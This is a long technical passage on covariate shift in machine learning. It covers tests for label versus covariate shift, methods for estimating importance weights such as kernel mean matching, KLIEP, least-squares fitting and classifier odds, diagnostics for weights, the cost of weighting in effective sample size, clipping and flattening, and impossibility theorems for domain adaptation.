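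Examining only coughing patients can halve the number of examinations needed. Among these patients, covariate shift implies an illness rate of 30.8%, and label shift implies 80%. If doctors examine 20 randomly chosen coughing patients and choose label shift when at least 12 are ill, the chance of choosing the wrong assumption is again 1% or less, whichever is true. Selecting patients by input is valid here because the test compares values of p(y|x), but the sample no longer directly estimates the share of all patients who are ill.

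The common cold from the earlier example is much harder to rule out. With the cold, 10% of all target patients are ill, compared with 16.7% under covariate shift. Distinguishing these rates with error rates of 1% takes about 540 labels from randomly chosen patients. Among coughing patients, the rates are 16% and 30.8%, and about 170 labels are enough. In this example, a small sample can therefore reject label shift without showing whether covariate shift holds.

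Forty labels are also too few to replace the correction. If 20 of the 40 patients are ill, the estimated share is 50% with a standard error of 8 percentage points. Thousands of unlabelled patients can give a much more precise estimate once the assumption is settled. The labelled patients must be a random sample of the target, or of the target patients with the chosen input. Using patients the doctors had already chosen to test would bring back the selection problem of the biopsy data.

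## Estimating input weights under covariate shift

If covariate shift is a reasonable assumption, the next step is to estimate the input weight q(x)/p(x) for every source example. This requires only a sample of inputs from each population, without labels. When the input is a single yes-or-no answer, the weights can be estimated by counting. In the cough example, 26% of source patients and 50% of target patients cough, so the weights are 1.92 for a cough and 0.68 for no cough. With these weights, 1,000 source patients give an effective sample size of about 770.

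Counting fails when the input includes many symptoms. Ten yes-or-no symptoms allow 1,024 combinations and thirty allow more than a billion, so many target patients will have a combination that no source patient has. Any practical method must therefore also use data from patients with similar combinations.

### Why dividing two density estimates works badly

For continuous inputs, the obvious approach is to estimate p(x) and q(x) separately and divide. One way to estimate them is kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on every data point and adds up the bumps. Huang, Smola and colleagues raised two objections in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*. Small errors in the estimate of p(x) can produce very large weights, especially where source examples are few. If the true density at some point is 0.010 and the estimate is 0.002, the weight comes out five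 times too large. Estimating both distributions is also more work than the task requires, since only their ratio matters.

The ratio can be much simpler than the densities. In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues drew 100 source and 1,000 target inputs from normal distributions that differed only in the mean of the first coordinate, which was 0 in the source and 1 in the target. The true ratio is exp(x₁ − ½) for any number of coordinates, because the factors for the others cancel, but a density estimate has to describe every coordinate. As the number of coordinates rose from 1 to 20, the error of the weights from density estimation rose sharply. Methods that estimate the ratio directly tended to have smaller errors when suitably tuned.

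Direct estimation has since become the dominant strategy for covariate shift, according to *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026).

### Kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching (KMM), the method of Huang and colleagues, looks for weights that make the weighted source sample resemble the target sample. Matching the average of x is not enough, because two distributions with the same average can differ in spread or shape. KMM therefore matches the averages of a very long list of features φ(x) at once:

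minimise ‖ (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²

subject to 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ B and |(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ − 1| ≤ ε

Here the xᵢ are the n source inputs and the x′ⱼ are the m target inputs. Lipton and colleagues use the same distance to check label shift, except that here every source example has its own free weight.

Nobody has to write out the features. A kernel k(x, x′) is a measure of similarity that equals the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′). The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance, faster for a small width σ. Its feature list is so rich that two distributions with the same average features must be identical. Multiplying out the square leaves only kernel values:

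(1/n²) Σᵢ Σₗ wᵢ wₗ k(xᵢ, xₗ) − (2/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ) + constant

The first sum penalises large weights on source examples that are close together. The second favours large weights on source examples near many target examples. Once the kernel values are computed, a standard quadratic programming solver can find the weights.

The kernel matrix has n² entries for n source examples, so 100,000 examples require ten billion entries. *Fast and Accurate Importance Weighting for Correcting Sample Bias* (2022) describes this as the method's main computational burden on large datasets.

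KMM needs values for σ, B and ε. Huang and colleagues used B = 1,000 and ε = (√n − 1)/√n. With 100 source examples, this ε is 0.9, so the average weight can be anything from 0.1 to 1.9. The true weights average 1, so it is sensible to rescale the estimated weights afterwards. The kernel width σ is harder to choose. Sugiyama and colleagues point out that KMM produces weights only at the source points, so there is no weight function to evaluate on held-out inputs. Cross-validating the final classifier does not solve this, because ordinary cross-validation is biased under covariate shift and the corrected version needs the weights first. In their tests on nine benchmark datasets, the average prediction error with KMM weights was 2% below that of unweighted training at one width and 20% above it at another.

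Huang and colleagues also proved a bound on the gap between the two averages. Even with the true weights, the bound shrinks only as √(B²/n + 1/m), where B is the largest ratio. If B is ten times higher, keeping the same guarantee requires about a hundred times as many source examples. The bound does not depend on the number of input variables, but it also leaves out any error in the weights that the solver returns.

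### KLIEP and least-squares fitting

Two other methods estimate the weight as a function of x, which makes tuning easier. Both usually write it as a sum of Gaussian kernels,

ŵ(x) = Σₗ αₗ exp(−‖x − cₗ‖²/2σ²)

and estimate the coefficients αₗ. Sugiyama and colleagues place the centres cₗ on up to 100 randomly chosen target inputs, because the ratio tends to be large where target inputs are common.

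Their method, the Kullback–Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure (KLIEP), starts from the fact that the correct weight turns p(x) into q(x). The Kullback–Leibler divergence from q(x) to ŵ(x)p(x) equals a constant minus the target average of log ŵ(x). Minimising the divergence therefore means solving

maximise Σⱼ log ŵ(x′ⱼ)

subject to (1/n) Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ) = 1 and all αₗ ≥ 0

The algorithm starts with positive coefficients, takes a small step that increases the objective, adjusts the coefficients to satisfy the constraints again, and repeats until they stop changing. Because the problem is convex, any local optimum is also a global optimum.

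To choose σ, one divides the target inputs into, say, five parts. For each candidate width, one fits ŵ on four parts and averages log ŵ over the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. One then picks the width with the highest overall average. This holds out no source examples, which are often scarce. With a fixed number of kernels, the computation in each step grows in proportion to the number of target inputs, and trying ten widths with five parts takes fifty fits.

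KLIEP estimates weights poorly where the source and target inputs overlap little. Suppose a tenth of the target inputs form a cluster far from every source example. Raising ŵ in that cluster increases the objective, and the constraint only requires that ŵ average 1 over the source examples. At the optimum, the kernels in the cluster account for about a tenth of the total source weight. Because a Gaussian kernel falls off quickly, nearly all of that weight goes to the few source examples closest to the cluster, even if they barely resemble it.

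Least-squares fitting replaces the divergence with the squared error of the weight, averaged over the source. Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama (2009), in *Condition Number Analysis of Kernel-based Density Ratio Estimation*, describe a version called uLSIF, for unconstrained least-squares importance fitting. The squared error contains the unknown true weight w(x), but since w(x)p(x) = q(x), the product of ŵ and w averaged over the source is simply ŵ averaged over the target. What remains, apart from a constant, can be computed from the two samples:

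minimise (1/2n) Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ)² − (1/m) Σⱼ ŵ(x′ⱼ) + (λ/2) Σₗ αₗ²

The last term penalises large coefficients. Let h(x) be the vector of kernel values at x, H the source average of h(x)h(x)ᵀ and g the target average of h(x). The solution is α = (H + λI)⁻¹ g, where I is the identity matrix. One sets any negative weights to zero afterwards.

This needs no iteration. With 100 kernels, it requires solving 100 equations, however many examples there are, and building H takes time proportional to n. Another formula gives the error from leaving out each example in turn, so trying many values of σ and λ takes little computation. Kanamori and colleagues also analyse a version with a kernel on every data point. This version requires solving n equations, but they prove that its optimisation problem is numerically better behaved than that of a comparable form of KMM.

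The penalty pulls the weights towards zero. In the cough example, with one coefficient for each answer and λ = 0.1, the weights would be 0.5/(0.26 + 0.1) = 1.39 and 0.5/(0.74 + 0.1) = 0.60. The squared error is an average over the source, so errors count least where source examples are rare, which is often where the weights are largest.

### Classifying examples as source or target

The fourth method uses any classifier that outputs probabilities. One pools the n source and m target inputs, labels each with its population, and trains the classifier to predict that label. In the pooled data, the odds that an input x comes from the target are m q(x) / [n p(x)]. Correcting for the sample sizes gives the weight:

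w(x) = (n/m) · P(target|x) / P(source|x)

With 1,000 source and 5,000 target patients, the pooled data contain 260 coughing source patients and 2,500 coughing target patients. The odds that a coughing patient comes from the target are therefore 9.6 to 1, and multiplying them by 1,000/5,000 gives a weight of 1.92. Without this multiplication, every weight would be five times too large. That would change the balance between the loss and any penalty on the model's complexity, but not which classifier minimises a plain weighted average of the loss.

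DetectShift, the method for testing shifts with target labels, estimates its ratios in the same way. The approach is popular because it needs no special software. The only settings are the classifier's, which can be tuned by ordinary cross-validation, and the only major computation is training the classifier. Logistic regression and neural networks can handle far more data than methods that use a kernel matrix.

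The probabilities must be calibrated, however, and small errors near 1 can change the odds greatly. A probability of 0.99 means odds of 99, but 0.999 means 999. A flexible classifier can also memorise its training data and assign every source example a probability near zero of being from the target. To avoid this, one can split the source data into parts and compute each part's weights with a classifier trained on the others. A classifier that is too simple has the opposite problem and gives every example a weight near 1.

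Sugiyama and colleagues found that KLIEP was significantly more accurate than logistic regression in their experiment with normal distributions. But they gave the logistic regression Gaussian kernels as inputs. Ordinary logistic regression on the raw coordinates can represent the true ratio exactly, because the logarithm of that ratio is x₁ − ½, which is linear.

All four direct methods return 1.92 and 0.68 in the cough example if they have a free weight for each answer and no penalty. They differ in how they smooth between data points, so their relative accuracy depends on the data.

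In *KMM-CP*, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) compared ways of estimating weights for conformal prediction, a technique that outputs a set of labels meant to contain the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. They used five collections of molecules, each with a property to predict, and took the 15% of molecules farthest from the centre of each collection as the target. They computed the weights from 64 features learned by a neural network. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the chosen and actual frequencies.

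| Property | No weights | Two densities, 64 features | Two densities, 8 features | Logistic regression | KMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 16.6 | 13.7 | 9.3 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Toxicity (Tox21) | 40.9 | 32.3 | 10.3 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Entry into the brain | 42.4 | 36.4 | 32.9 | 39.6 | 31.9 |
| Heart toxicity | 3.4 | 9.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Activity against HIV | 18.5 | 29.1 | 14.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 |

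Reducing the features from 64 to 8 improved the density-based weights on every dataset, as expected if dimension is their main problem. Among the methods using all 64 features, only KMM, with its weights capped at 30, never did worse than no weights. Logistic regression did much worse on the HIV data. However, overlap is unusually poor in this test, because splitting the data by distance from the centre leaves none in the molecular descriptions used for the split, so no true density ratio exists there. The cap may have helped KMM for that reason, and the result may not carry over to milder shifts.

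### Choosing the features

Label probabilities can be stable given the full input but not given a summary of it. In the earlier lung disease example, covariate shift held given smoking and the cough together, but not given the cough alone. The choice of inputs also affects the weights. Smokers make up 20% of the source and 60% of the target, so weights based on both inputs are 3 for smokers and 0.5 for non-smokers. These weights give the source an illness rate of 12.8%, which is the target's true rate. Coughing patients make up 20% of the source and 40% of the target, so weights based on the cough alone are 2 for patients who cough and 0.75 for those who don't. These weights match the target's cough rate but give an illness rate of 7.4%.

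Including an input that shifts without affecting the label makes the weights more uneven and has no benefit. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, analyse a model in which each irrelevant input x is uniform between 0 and 1 in the source and multiplies the weight by 1 + τ(2x − 1). Each such input divides the effective sample size by 1 + τ²/3. When τ = 0.9, one input divides the effective sample size by 1.27, and ten divide it by about 11. The main term in the error of a simple weighted predictor grows by the same factor, even when the weights are accurate.

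For images and other complex inputs, a natural compromise is to compute weights on a learned representation r(x), such as the output of a neural network's hidden layer. For this to be valid, Jiao and colleagues require that x contain no further information about the label once r(x) is known. If this is true in the source and covariate shift holds for x, then p(y|r) is the same in both populations. The correct weight for a value of r is then the average input weight of all source inputs with that value. Averaging removes variation in the weights that is unrelated to the label, so the effective sample size cannot fall.

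Their method has three stages, each using separate data in the theoretical version. First, a network learns a representation that depends strongly on the source labels. A classifier then distinguishes source from target examples using only this representation, and its odds give the weights. Finally, they fit a predictor to the weighted source examples. If the representation loses relevant information, their error bound has an extra term for the difference between p(y|r) and q(y|r).

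In theory, reducing the number of dimensions helps a lot. For n samples in d dimensions, and functions of smoothness β, the upper bound on the error shrinks roughly as n^(−β/(2β+d)). With β = 2, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data in 5 dimensions, but 2⁵² times as much in 100. The actual error may be smaller than the bound, which assumes that the representation keeps everything relevant and that the ratio has a finite maximum.

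In experiments on six datasets, weights computed on the representation gave higher accuracy than weights computed on the original inputs or no weights, with the same representation in each case. The theory covers the full weights, but the experiments raised them to a power of at most 1. The advantage also disappeared on photographs from four sources when training started from a network already trained on a large image collection. The method reached 85.9% accuracy on one target, compared with 95.8% for ordinary training without adaptation, and was less accurate than all ten alternatives on three of the four targets. Covariate shift may not hold between these photo collections, so the results don't show that the weights caused the failure.

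Without target labels, one can check a representation r(x) only on source data. One way is to test whether a classifier that receives both x and r(x) predicts held-out labels better than one that receives r(x) alone. If it does, r(x) has lost information that helps predict the label. Finding no improvement is weaker evidence that r(x) has kept this information, because a feature that matters only for inputs that are rare in the source will hardly affect the comparison, and those inputs may be common in the target.

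### Ratios with no upper limit

Overlap keeps the weight finite at each input, but the weights can still be unbounded across inputs. In the experiment with normal distributions, the weight exp(x₁ − ½) exceeds any bound once x₁ is large enough. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) write in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* that the classical theory of KMM, KLIEP and least-squares fitting typically assumes that the weights are bounded. The odds from a classifier have no upper bound, but the theory for them usually assumes that the weight follows a specific formula.

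Liu and colleagues propose three steps, using a mixing constant α between 0 and 1:

1. Estimate the relative ratio φ(x) = q(x) / [(1 − α)p(x) + αq(x)], which compares the target with a mixture of both populations. It can never exceed 1/α.
2. Cut the estimate off just below 1/α, at the value that corresponds to a chosen maximum weight D.
3. Convert it back with w(x) = (1 − α)φ(x) / [1 − αφ(x)].

The cut-off is essential because the conversion magnifies errors. With α = ½, a relative ratio of 1.98 corresponds to a weight of 99 and 1.99 to a weight of 199, so an error of half a percent doubles the weight. As the samples grow, D can rise, so the estimate converges to the true ratio if φ is sufficiently smooth and very large weights are rare enough that w(x)^p has a finite source average for some p > 2.

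This approach requires a large amount of unlabelled data. For the least smooth ratios their theory covers, the number of unlabelled inputs from each population must grow as the square of the number of labelled examples to achieve a near-optimal error rate for all the label functions they consider. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labelled examples would require a million unlabelled inputs from each population. For smoother ratios, the exponent falls from 2 towards 1. The results are proofs about predicting numerical labels, without experiments.

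Other remedies make the weights less variable but introduce some bias. Kimura and Hino describe using the relative ratio itself as the weight, or raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. In the cough example, taking square roots gives weights of 1.39 and 0.82. The effective sample size rises from 770 to about 940, but coughing patients make up 37% of the weighted source instead of 50%.

When the source and target populations differ greatly, telescoping can help. It builds a chain of intermediate datasets, each a little more like the target, then estimates the ratio between each neighbouring pair and multiplies the results. These ratios are easier to estimate than the ratio between source and target directly. But telescoping only improves the estimate of the ratio. If the true weights are concentrated on five source examples, even perfectly estimated weights will be concentrated on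 those five.

### Checking the weights

The largest weight is worth checking before training. If one of 1,000 examples has a weight of 100 and the others share the remaining 900 equally, the effective sample size is about 92. In general, if one example has a share s of the total weight, the effective sample size is at most 1/s². Inspecting the few examples with the largest weights often reveals why those weights are so large, such as a data-entry error or a patient group that the source barely covers.

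The effective sample size can be high even when overlap is poor. Suppose 30% of target patients are over 80 and the source contains none, while the age distribution among younger patients is the same in both. The true weight of every source patient is then 0.7. Since the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the full 1,000 despite the missing group. The problem is visible in the average weight, which would be 1 with full overlap. Methods that force the average to 1, such as KLIEP, remove this evidence.

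Another check compares feature averages. After weighting, the source mean of each input should be close to its target mean, relative to the input's standard deviation. Comparing the means of squares and products of inputs can also reveal differences in spread and in how inputs occur together. Because KMM is fitted to match certain features, a good match on those features is little evidence that the weights are right. It is better to compare other features, or to use target inputs set aside beforehand. In the over-80s example, the average age would still differ after weighting, whatever the effective sample size. However, as the lung disease example shows, relevant features left out of the check may still be unbalanced when the chosen ones match.

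One should also check how well a classifier separates source from target on held-out data. Nearly perfect separation is a sign that overlap is missing, at least in the features the classifier uses. The overall score can hide a local gap, so one should also look at the predicted probabilities for individual target examples. In the example of patients over 80, the classifier would rank a random target patient above a random source patient only 65% of the time, counting ties as half, yet it would give every patient over 80 a probability near 1 of belonging to the target.

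The remedy depends on which features separate the populations. If the feature is irrelevant to the disease, such as a scanner's mark in the corner of each image, removing it may restore overlap. If it is relevant, such as age, the options are to collect labels for the missing group or to limit the correction to the rest. Laghuvarapu and colleagues automate the second option by letting KMM down-weight target examples that the source cannot match. Keeping about half of the target molecules cut the gap on the HIV data from 8.7 to 1.3 percentage points, but the lower figure applies only to the molecules they kept.

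## When weighting by inputs improves a classifier and when it harms it

Under covariate shift, the best possible prediction for each input is the same in the training and target populations. Weighting therefore helps only when the model is too inflexible to make that prediction for every input, and when the better fit to the target population outweighs the loss in effective sample size.

### A straight boundary fitted to a curved one

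Suppose a blood marker is spread evenly between 0 and 100 in every age group, and patients are ill if their value exceeds a cut-off that depends on age. The true cut-off is 60 at age 40, 40 at age 60, and 60 at age 80. The model can only draw a straight line, so its cut-off must change by the same amount between ages 40 and 60 as between ages 60 and 80. It can match the true cut-off at any two of these ages, but not at all three.

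In the source, 60% of patients are 40, 30% are 60 and 10% are 80. In the target, the shares of the youngest and oldest groups are swapped. The three candidate lines then have these error rates:

| Model's cut-offs at ages 40, 60 and 80 | Patients it gets wrong | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40, 20 | 40% of 80-year-olds | 4% | 24% |
| 60, 60, 60 | 20% of 60-year-olds | 6% | 6% |
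| 20, 40, 60 | 40% of 40-year-olds | 24% | 4% |

Minimising the number of errors on a large source sample gives the first line. Minimising the weighted errors, with input weights of 1/6, 1 and 6, gives the third line and cuts the target error from 24% to 4%. If the model also had a term for age squared, it could match all three cut-offs, and weighting would make no difference.

In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira proved a general result about weighting in maximum likelihood estimation, the usual way to fit a logistic regression, which picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) explain in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that when the model is misspecified, unweighted training converges, as the sample grows,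 to the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth averaged over the source inputs, while weighted training converges to the model that minimizes this divergence averaged over the target inputs.

The gain from weighting depends on how badly the model fits. If the true cut-offs were 51, 50 and 51, the unweighted line would misclassify 1.2% of target patients and the weighted line 0.2%. The weights would be the same as before, so 1,000 source patients would still give an effective sample size of only about 255. With a small sample, that loss of precision could easily outweigh a gain of one percentage point.

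### When the model contains the true relation

If some setting of the model's parameters gives the true p(y|x), weighted and unweighted training reach the same answer with unlimited data, so weighting has nothing to correct. Tian (2024) proves this in *Lecture 3*. The true parameters have the highest expected log-likelihood at every input, because any other parameters fall short by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Since the true parameters are best at every input, they are also best on average under any distribution of inputs.

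With limited data, unweighted training is usually more precise. Shimodaira showed that in large samples it is the best of all the weighted versions of maximum likelihood. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended this to finite samples and to all possible methods. They proved that, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, the excess loss of unweighted maximum likelihood on the target is at most

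Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of source examples, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the source and target. Fisher information measures how precisely data from a population pin down the parameters. The inverse of I_S therefore describes the uncertainty that the source leaves, and I_T describes how much that uncertainty matters for predictions on the target. Ge and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound of the same order, so no other method can do substantially better across the model's possible parameters, even if it knows the target's input distribution.

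In their example of linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, the penalty for a shift is mild. With ten independent normal inputs of variance 1, the trace is 10 without a shift. If the mean of the inputs moves by a total distance of 2, the trace rises to 14, so the guarantee worsens by only 40%. The penalty is mild because a linear model that is correct everywhere can extrapolate from the source data to the target data.

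The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true relationship between inputs and labels, that the log-likelihood is smooth with a single best solution, and that the source data determine every parameter. It also requires a large sample. In Ge and colleagues' logistic regression example, the required number of examples grows with the fourth power of the number of inputs, so ten inputs require 10,000 times a constant, though they concede that this requirement may be too strict. They argue that the result is relevant to modern machine learning because very large models come close to representing the true relationship. But such models often have more parameters than training examples, and the theorem does not cover that case.

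Ge and colleagues confirm that when the model is misspecified, unweighted training can converge to the wrong answer even though weighted training converges to the right one. They also construct a case in which no method substantially improves on weighted maximum likelihood. Unlike their guarantee for the unweighted method, their guarantee for the weighted method requires the weights to be bounded.

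### Flexible models without weights

Some models have no fixed formula and can adapt to almost any pattern as the data grow. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, predicts the majority label among the k training examples closest to a new input. Because it uses only the labels of those nearby examples, having too many source examples elsewhere does not distort its prediction. However, a shift can make the nearest examples more distant.

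In *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, Kpotufe and Martinet (2018) use a number γ, the transfer exponent, to measure how poorly the source data cover the target inputs. They compare the shares of source and target inputs within a distance r of a target input. The ratio of the source share to the target share may shrink as r gets smaller, but no faster than a constant times r^γ. The exponent γ is 0 if the input weights have a finite maximum, and infinite if the source has no examples near some target inputs.

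Unweighted nearest neighbours, with a suitable k, provably achieves the best possible worst-case rate of improvement when p(y|x) changes gradually with x. The lower bound applies even to methods that know p(x) and q(x) exactly, and therefore the true weights, so weighting cannot improve this rate. It may still help in a particular problem.

This holds even where weighting fails completely. One example is a target spread evenly between −1 and 1 with a source whose density is proportional to x², so that examples near 0 are rare. The average squared weight is infinite, so the effective sample size is useless, but γ is only 2. If p(y|x) changes at a limited rate with x, the bound on the excess error shrinks as n^(−1/5), compared with n^(−1/3) without a shift. Halving the bound therefore takes 32 times as many source examples instead of 8 times. Ignoring constants, 1,000 target labels contribute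 as much as 100,000 source labels.

Flexible models can be misspecified too. For example, a model that produces only smooth curves cannot exactly reproduce a probability that jumps at an age limit. Gogolashvili and colleagues proved that, in this misspecified case, kernel ridge regression, a flexible method that fits a weighted sum of kernels and penalises complicated solutions, converges to the best approximation its model class allows. The weights determine the input distribution for which this approximation is best. Without weights, that is the source distribution. The misfit shrinks as models become more flexible, so the gain from weighting should shrink too. Separately, weights can lose their effect while a neural network trains.

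Even a flexible model class that contains the true function may need weighting if some weights are extremely large. Ge and colleagues summarise results by Ma, Pathak and Wainwright on kernel ridge regression. If the weights are bounded, the unweighted method achieves the best possible convergence rate with a well-chosen penalty. If only the average squared weight is finite, a version with truncated weights achieves the best rate, while minimising the unweighted source error can fall short of it. With limited data, even such a flexible model has to trade off errors in one region against errors in another.

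### How quickly the effective sample shrinks

The cost of weighting can be calculated exactly for normally distributed inputs. Let the source inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the target inputs have mean μ and the same variance. The input weight is

w(x) = exp(μx − μ²/2)

The average of exp(tx) over the source is exp(t²/2). Setting t = 2μ gives the average squared weight:

average of w(x)² = exp(−μ²) · exp(2μ²) = exp(μ²)

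Since the weights average 1, the effective sample size is about n divided by the average squared weight, or n exp(−μ²). This is 37% of n when μ = 1, 1.8% when μ = 2 and 0.01% when μ = 3.

Small shifts in many inputs add up. With independent inputs, the average squared weight is exp(μ₁² + μ₂² + …), where each μ is the shift in one input, measured in standard deviations. Few people would notice a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in a histogram, and in a single input it leaves an effective sample size of 96% of the original. The same shift in 25 inputs leaves 37%, and in 100 inputs it leaves 1.8%.

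The effective sample size calculated from the data can be misleadingly high. When μ = 2, half of the average squared weight comes from source inputs above 4, but only about one source example in 30,000 has such an input. A sample of 1,000 will usually contain none, so its calculated effective sample size will usually exceed the theoretical 18.

Differences in spread can be worse than differences in mean. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) proves that when the source and target are normal distributions and the target is wider, the weights have a heavy tail. Its formula implies that the average squared weight is infinite once the target's variance is at least twice the source's (a standard deviation about 41% larger). A narrower target avoids this problem because its weights have a finite maximum.

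In the linear regression example with ten inputs and a total shift of 2, the unweighted trace was 14. The corresponding quantity for the weighted fit is exp(4) × 12.4, or about 677. In large samples, weighting would therefore make the excess error about 48 times larger, with no benefit because the model is correct.

Weighting also makes it harder to estimate a classifier's error. If each mistake counts as 1, the standard error of the weighted error rate can be as high as √(E[w²]/n), where E[w²] is the average squared weight and n is the number of source examples. With n = 1,000 and μ = 2, this limit is 23 percentage points.

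Training requires more than a good estimate for one classifier, because it compares many and picks the one that looks best. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, proved a bound in 2010 that covers every classifier in a class at once. For losses between 0 and 1, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

target risk ≤ weighted source risk + 2^(5/4) · √(average of w²) · [(k log(2en/k) + log(4/δ)) / n]^(3/8)

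Here k measures the flexibility of the class, and e is the base of the natural logarithm. The bound holds if the average squared weight is finite, even if the weights have no maximum. To keep the last term constant, n must grow roughly as the average squared weight to the power 4/3. A shift of μ = 2 requires about 200 times as many examples, ignoring the logarithm. Because the bound is an upper limit on the error, fewer examples may be enough.

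### Clipping and flattening the weights

Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen cap with the cap. Flattening raises each weight to a power λ between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). The square roots in the cough example correspond to λ = 1/2.

In the normal example, flattening has a simple effect. The weighted source has mean λμ instead of μ, and the effective sample is exp(−λ²μ²) of the full sample. For μ = 2, the options compare as follows:

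| Weights | Mean of the weighted source | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| Square root of the full weights | 1 | 37% |
| Full weights, capped at 10 | 1.56 | 15% |
| Full weights | 2 | 1.8% |

The last part of the correction causes by far the largest proportional loss of effective examples. Taking the square root of each weight moves the weighted training mean halfway to the target mean and keeps 20 times as many effective examples as the full weights. Gogolashvili and colleagues proved that a well-chosen cap on the weights can make weighted kernel ridge regression converge faster than it does with the true weights.

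The best λ depends on how badly the model fits, how noisy the labels are and how uneven the weights are. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) fit a linear regression for each λ from 0 to 1, for example in steps of 0.1, and average the fitted models instead of picking one. They choose each model's share by minimising the sum of a variance penalty and a measure of how far the averaged predictions are from those of the fully weighted model, which has little bias in large samples.

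If the linear model is misspecified, the method's excess error approaches that of the best possible average of these models. If the model is correct and the penalty grows with the sample size, models with λ close to 0 receive nearly all of the share in the average. The proofs of both results assume a finite maximum weight and sufficiently accurate estimates of the weights.

In simulations, Zhang and colleagues fitted a straight-line model to data with cubic and interaction terms. With few examples and noisy labels, weighting rarely improved on unweighted regression. As the noise fell, the model's poor fit mattered more and stronger weighting became competitive.

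They also used records of births in 2016 to predict birth weights in the United States in 2024 from about 20 characteristics of the mother and child. Each of 1,000 repetitions used a small labelled sample from 2016, 1,000 unlabelled births from 2024, and another 1,000 births from 2024 to measure the error. The table shows how much, on average, each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in the same repetition, in thousandths of a squared kilogram.

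| Labelled births from 2016 | Averaging over λ | No weights | Full weights | Clipped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.3 | 11.2 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 150 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Unweighted training did better than full weighting at every sample size, although the gap nearly closed at 200 births. Clipping the largest tenth of the weights hardly helped. The averages reported here use a penalty that grows with the sample size. All these results are for linear regression with squared error, so they do not show that averaging works equally well for classifiers.

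In *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024) offer another way to reduce the damage from badly estimated weights. They first train a flexible model to predict the labels. They then fit the simple model they want to use, such as a linear or logistic regression, to the flexible model's predictions on the target inputs. Finally, they correct for the flexible model's mistakes, which they estimate from the weighted source examples. The result converges to the best simple model for the target if either the weights or the flexible model's predictions converge to the truth. There is no such guarantee if both are wrong, and the theory again assumes a finite maximum weight.

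### Tasks that no method can tell apart

The theorems so far assume that the source contains enough information about the target. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that the covariate shift assumption guarantees little by itself. Its examples use inputs between 0 and 1 and classifiers that predict class 1 below a threshold and class 0 above it.

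In the first example, 1,000 possible source inputs, all in class 0, alternate along a line with 1,000 possible target inputs, all in class 1. No input occurs in both populations, so the example is consistent with covariate shift. The two input distributions also look almost identical, because the shares of source and target inputs in any interval differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. But a threshold that is perfect on the source predicts class 0 everywhere and is wrong on essentially the whole target. Weighting cannot help, because every source example has the same label.

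The example violates overlap, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that giving every target input a very small probability in the source, such as one in a billion, formally fixes this. A source sample of ordinary size will still almost never contain such an input.

Their second example consists of two tasks with the same source data. The source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all belong to class 1 except those between 0.7 and 0.9, which belong to class 0. The best single threshold for the source is 0.7, with an error of 10%. The target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1.

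- In the first task, the target inputs belong to class 1. The unweighted threshold gets all of them wrong. Weighting discards the source examples below 0.9, so the classifier learns to predict class 1 and makes no errors.
- In the second task, the target inputs belong to class 0. The unweighted threshold is now always right, and the weighted classifier is always wrong.

In this simple form, the second task violates covariate shift, because inputs above 0.9 belong to class 1 in the source and class 0 in the target. Ben-David and colleagues fix this by using the alternating points again. Between 0.9 and 1, source and target inputs alternate, so the source labels no longer determine the target labels and both tasks satisfy covariate shift. A learning method receives the same data in both tasks. Whatever classifier it returns, the error rates on the two tasks add up to 100%, so at least one is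 50% or more.

Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift does not guarantee successful training, even when combined with only one of two further conditions. The first is that the two input distributions are close, as judged by the regions on which classifiers in the class can disagree. The second is that a single classifier in the class does well on both populations. Earlier work had shown that ordinary unweighted training succeeds when both conditions hold, even without covariate shift.

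### Assumptions that make learning possible

One reply is to require substantial overlap between the source and target, for instance by limiting how large the weights can be. This rules out inputs that are a billion times rarer in the source than in the target, but the required sample can still be enormous. If both populations are spread evenly over a million possible inputs, then 1,000 source examples and 1,000 target examples will have only about one input in common. If labels can vary arbitrarily from one input to the next, the source examples are of almost no use for predicting the labels of the other target inputs.

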